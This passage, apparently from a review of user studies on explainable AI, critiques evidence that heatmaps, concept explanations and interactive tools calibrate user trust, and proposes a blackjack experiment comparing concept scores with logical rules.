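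The heatmaps may not be the cause, because no group judged the predictions without them. The answers may also be unreliable. Fifty-eight percent of these workers described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced, which is surprisingly high for a general online workforce. People who overstate their experience to qualify for paid work may also rush through the questions. Still, the result is a reason not to treat users' confidence as evidence that they have understood a heatmap.

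Concepts don't seem to protect people from this problem. In the skin study, the model was right about seven of the ten images. The doctors gave the right diagnosis in 78 percent of cases and agreed with the model's first suggestion about as often. If they were choosing between "malignant" and "benign", they must have agreed with about nine in ten of the model's correct suggestions and about half of its wrong ones. Some images may have misled both the doctors and the model. Since every doctor saw the model's suggestions, we can't tell how many of these errors they would have made alone.

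Furby and colleagues are more optimistic about interventions and conclude that they helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. Doctors agreed with the model's first suggestion on 82 percent of the images where they left the sliders alone and on 66 percent where they used them, which is close to the model's accuracy of 70 percent.

This conclusion has two problems. Doctors chose when to use the sliders, and they may have used them mainly when they already doubted the suggestion, in which case the doubt caused both the slider use and the disagreement. Also, an agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy doesn't show that doctors trusted the model at the right times. A doctor who agrees with a model on seven images out of ten, when it is right about seven, could have accepted all three of its mistakes and rejected three of its correct answers. Counting how often people accept wrong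 suggestions and reject correct ones would be a better measure.

The drawings by Zhang and colleagues could make a classifier's mistakes more convincing. Their program adjusts the lines so that the drawing resembles both the photo and the predicted label. If the classifier mistakes a grimace for a smile, the program pushes the drawing towards a smile, and someone who looks only at the drawing may believe the label. Quick recognition, which counts as a success when the prediction is correct, would then make the error harder to notice.

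Interactive explanations carry a similar risk. Panigrahi and colleagues worry that users could keep editing an image until the explanation matches what they already believe. Similarly, a user who tries ten queries with formulas and remembers only the one that looks like a rule of grammar may become more confident without understanding the model any better.

### Was it the concepts or the logic?

A formula over named concepts uses names where a heatmap uses regions, and it also shows how the parts combine. An experiment that changes both of these at once can't show which one helped. The studies here mostly varied something other than these two features.

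| Study | What differed between conditions | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | how a method chose regions, or no explanation | predicted the model's answers |
| Furby and colleagues | concepts, sliders and saliency maps, added in turn | played blackjack or diagnosed skin conditions |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | static or interactive display | found the most and least important parts |
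| Zhang and colleagues | drawing, saliency map or photo | named an expression |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | source of the concepts in a formula | rated the concepts |
| Labarta and colleagues | colours of a heatmap | judged whether the model was right |

Only the blackjack experiment isolates the effect of named concepts. It compared players who saw only a suggested move with players who also saw the concepts, and found a modest benefit from adding the concepts. None of the six studies isolates the effect of logical form, because none compares a formula with a list of separate scores for the same concepts.

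Blackjack would be a good setting for that comparison. One group could see a score for each concept and another a short rule about the same concepts, such as "stand, because the cards add up to 17 and no ace counts as 11". Everyone would then predict the model's moves for new hands without help. The test should include pairs of hands with the same sum, only one of which has an ace counted as 11, because the rule helps players more there than separate scores do. It should also include moves where the model departs from the usual strategy, since experienced players could predict the other moves from their own knowledge.

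Another group could see plausible rules that the model doesn't follow, to test whether rules are too persuasive. If these players accept the model's bad suggestions as readily as players who see its real rules, but predict its moves less well, then plausible rules are enough to make people trust the model, even when they don't help people understand it.
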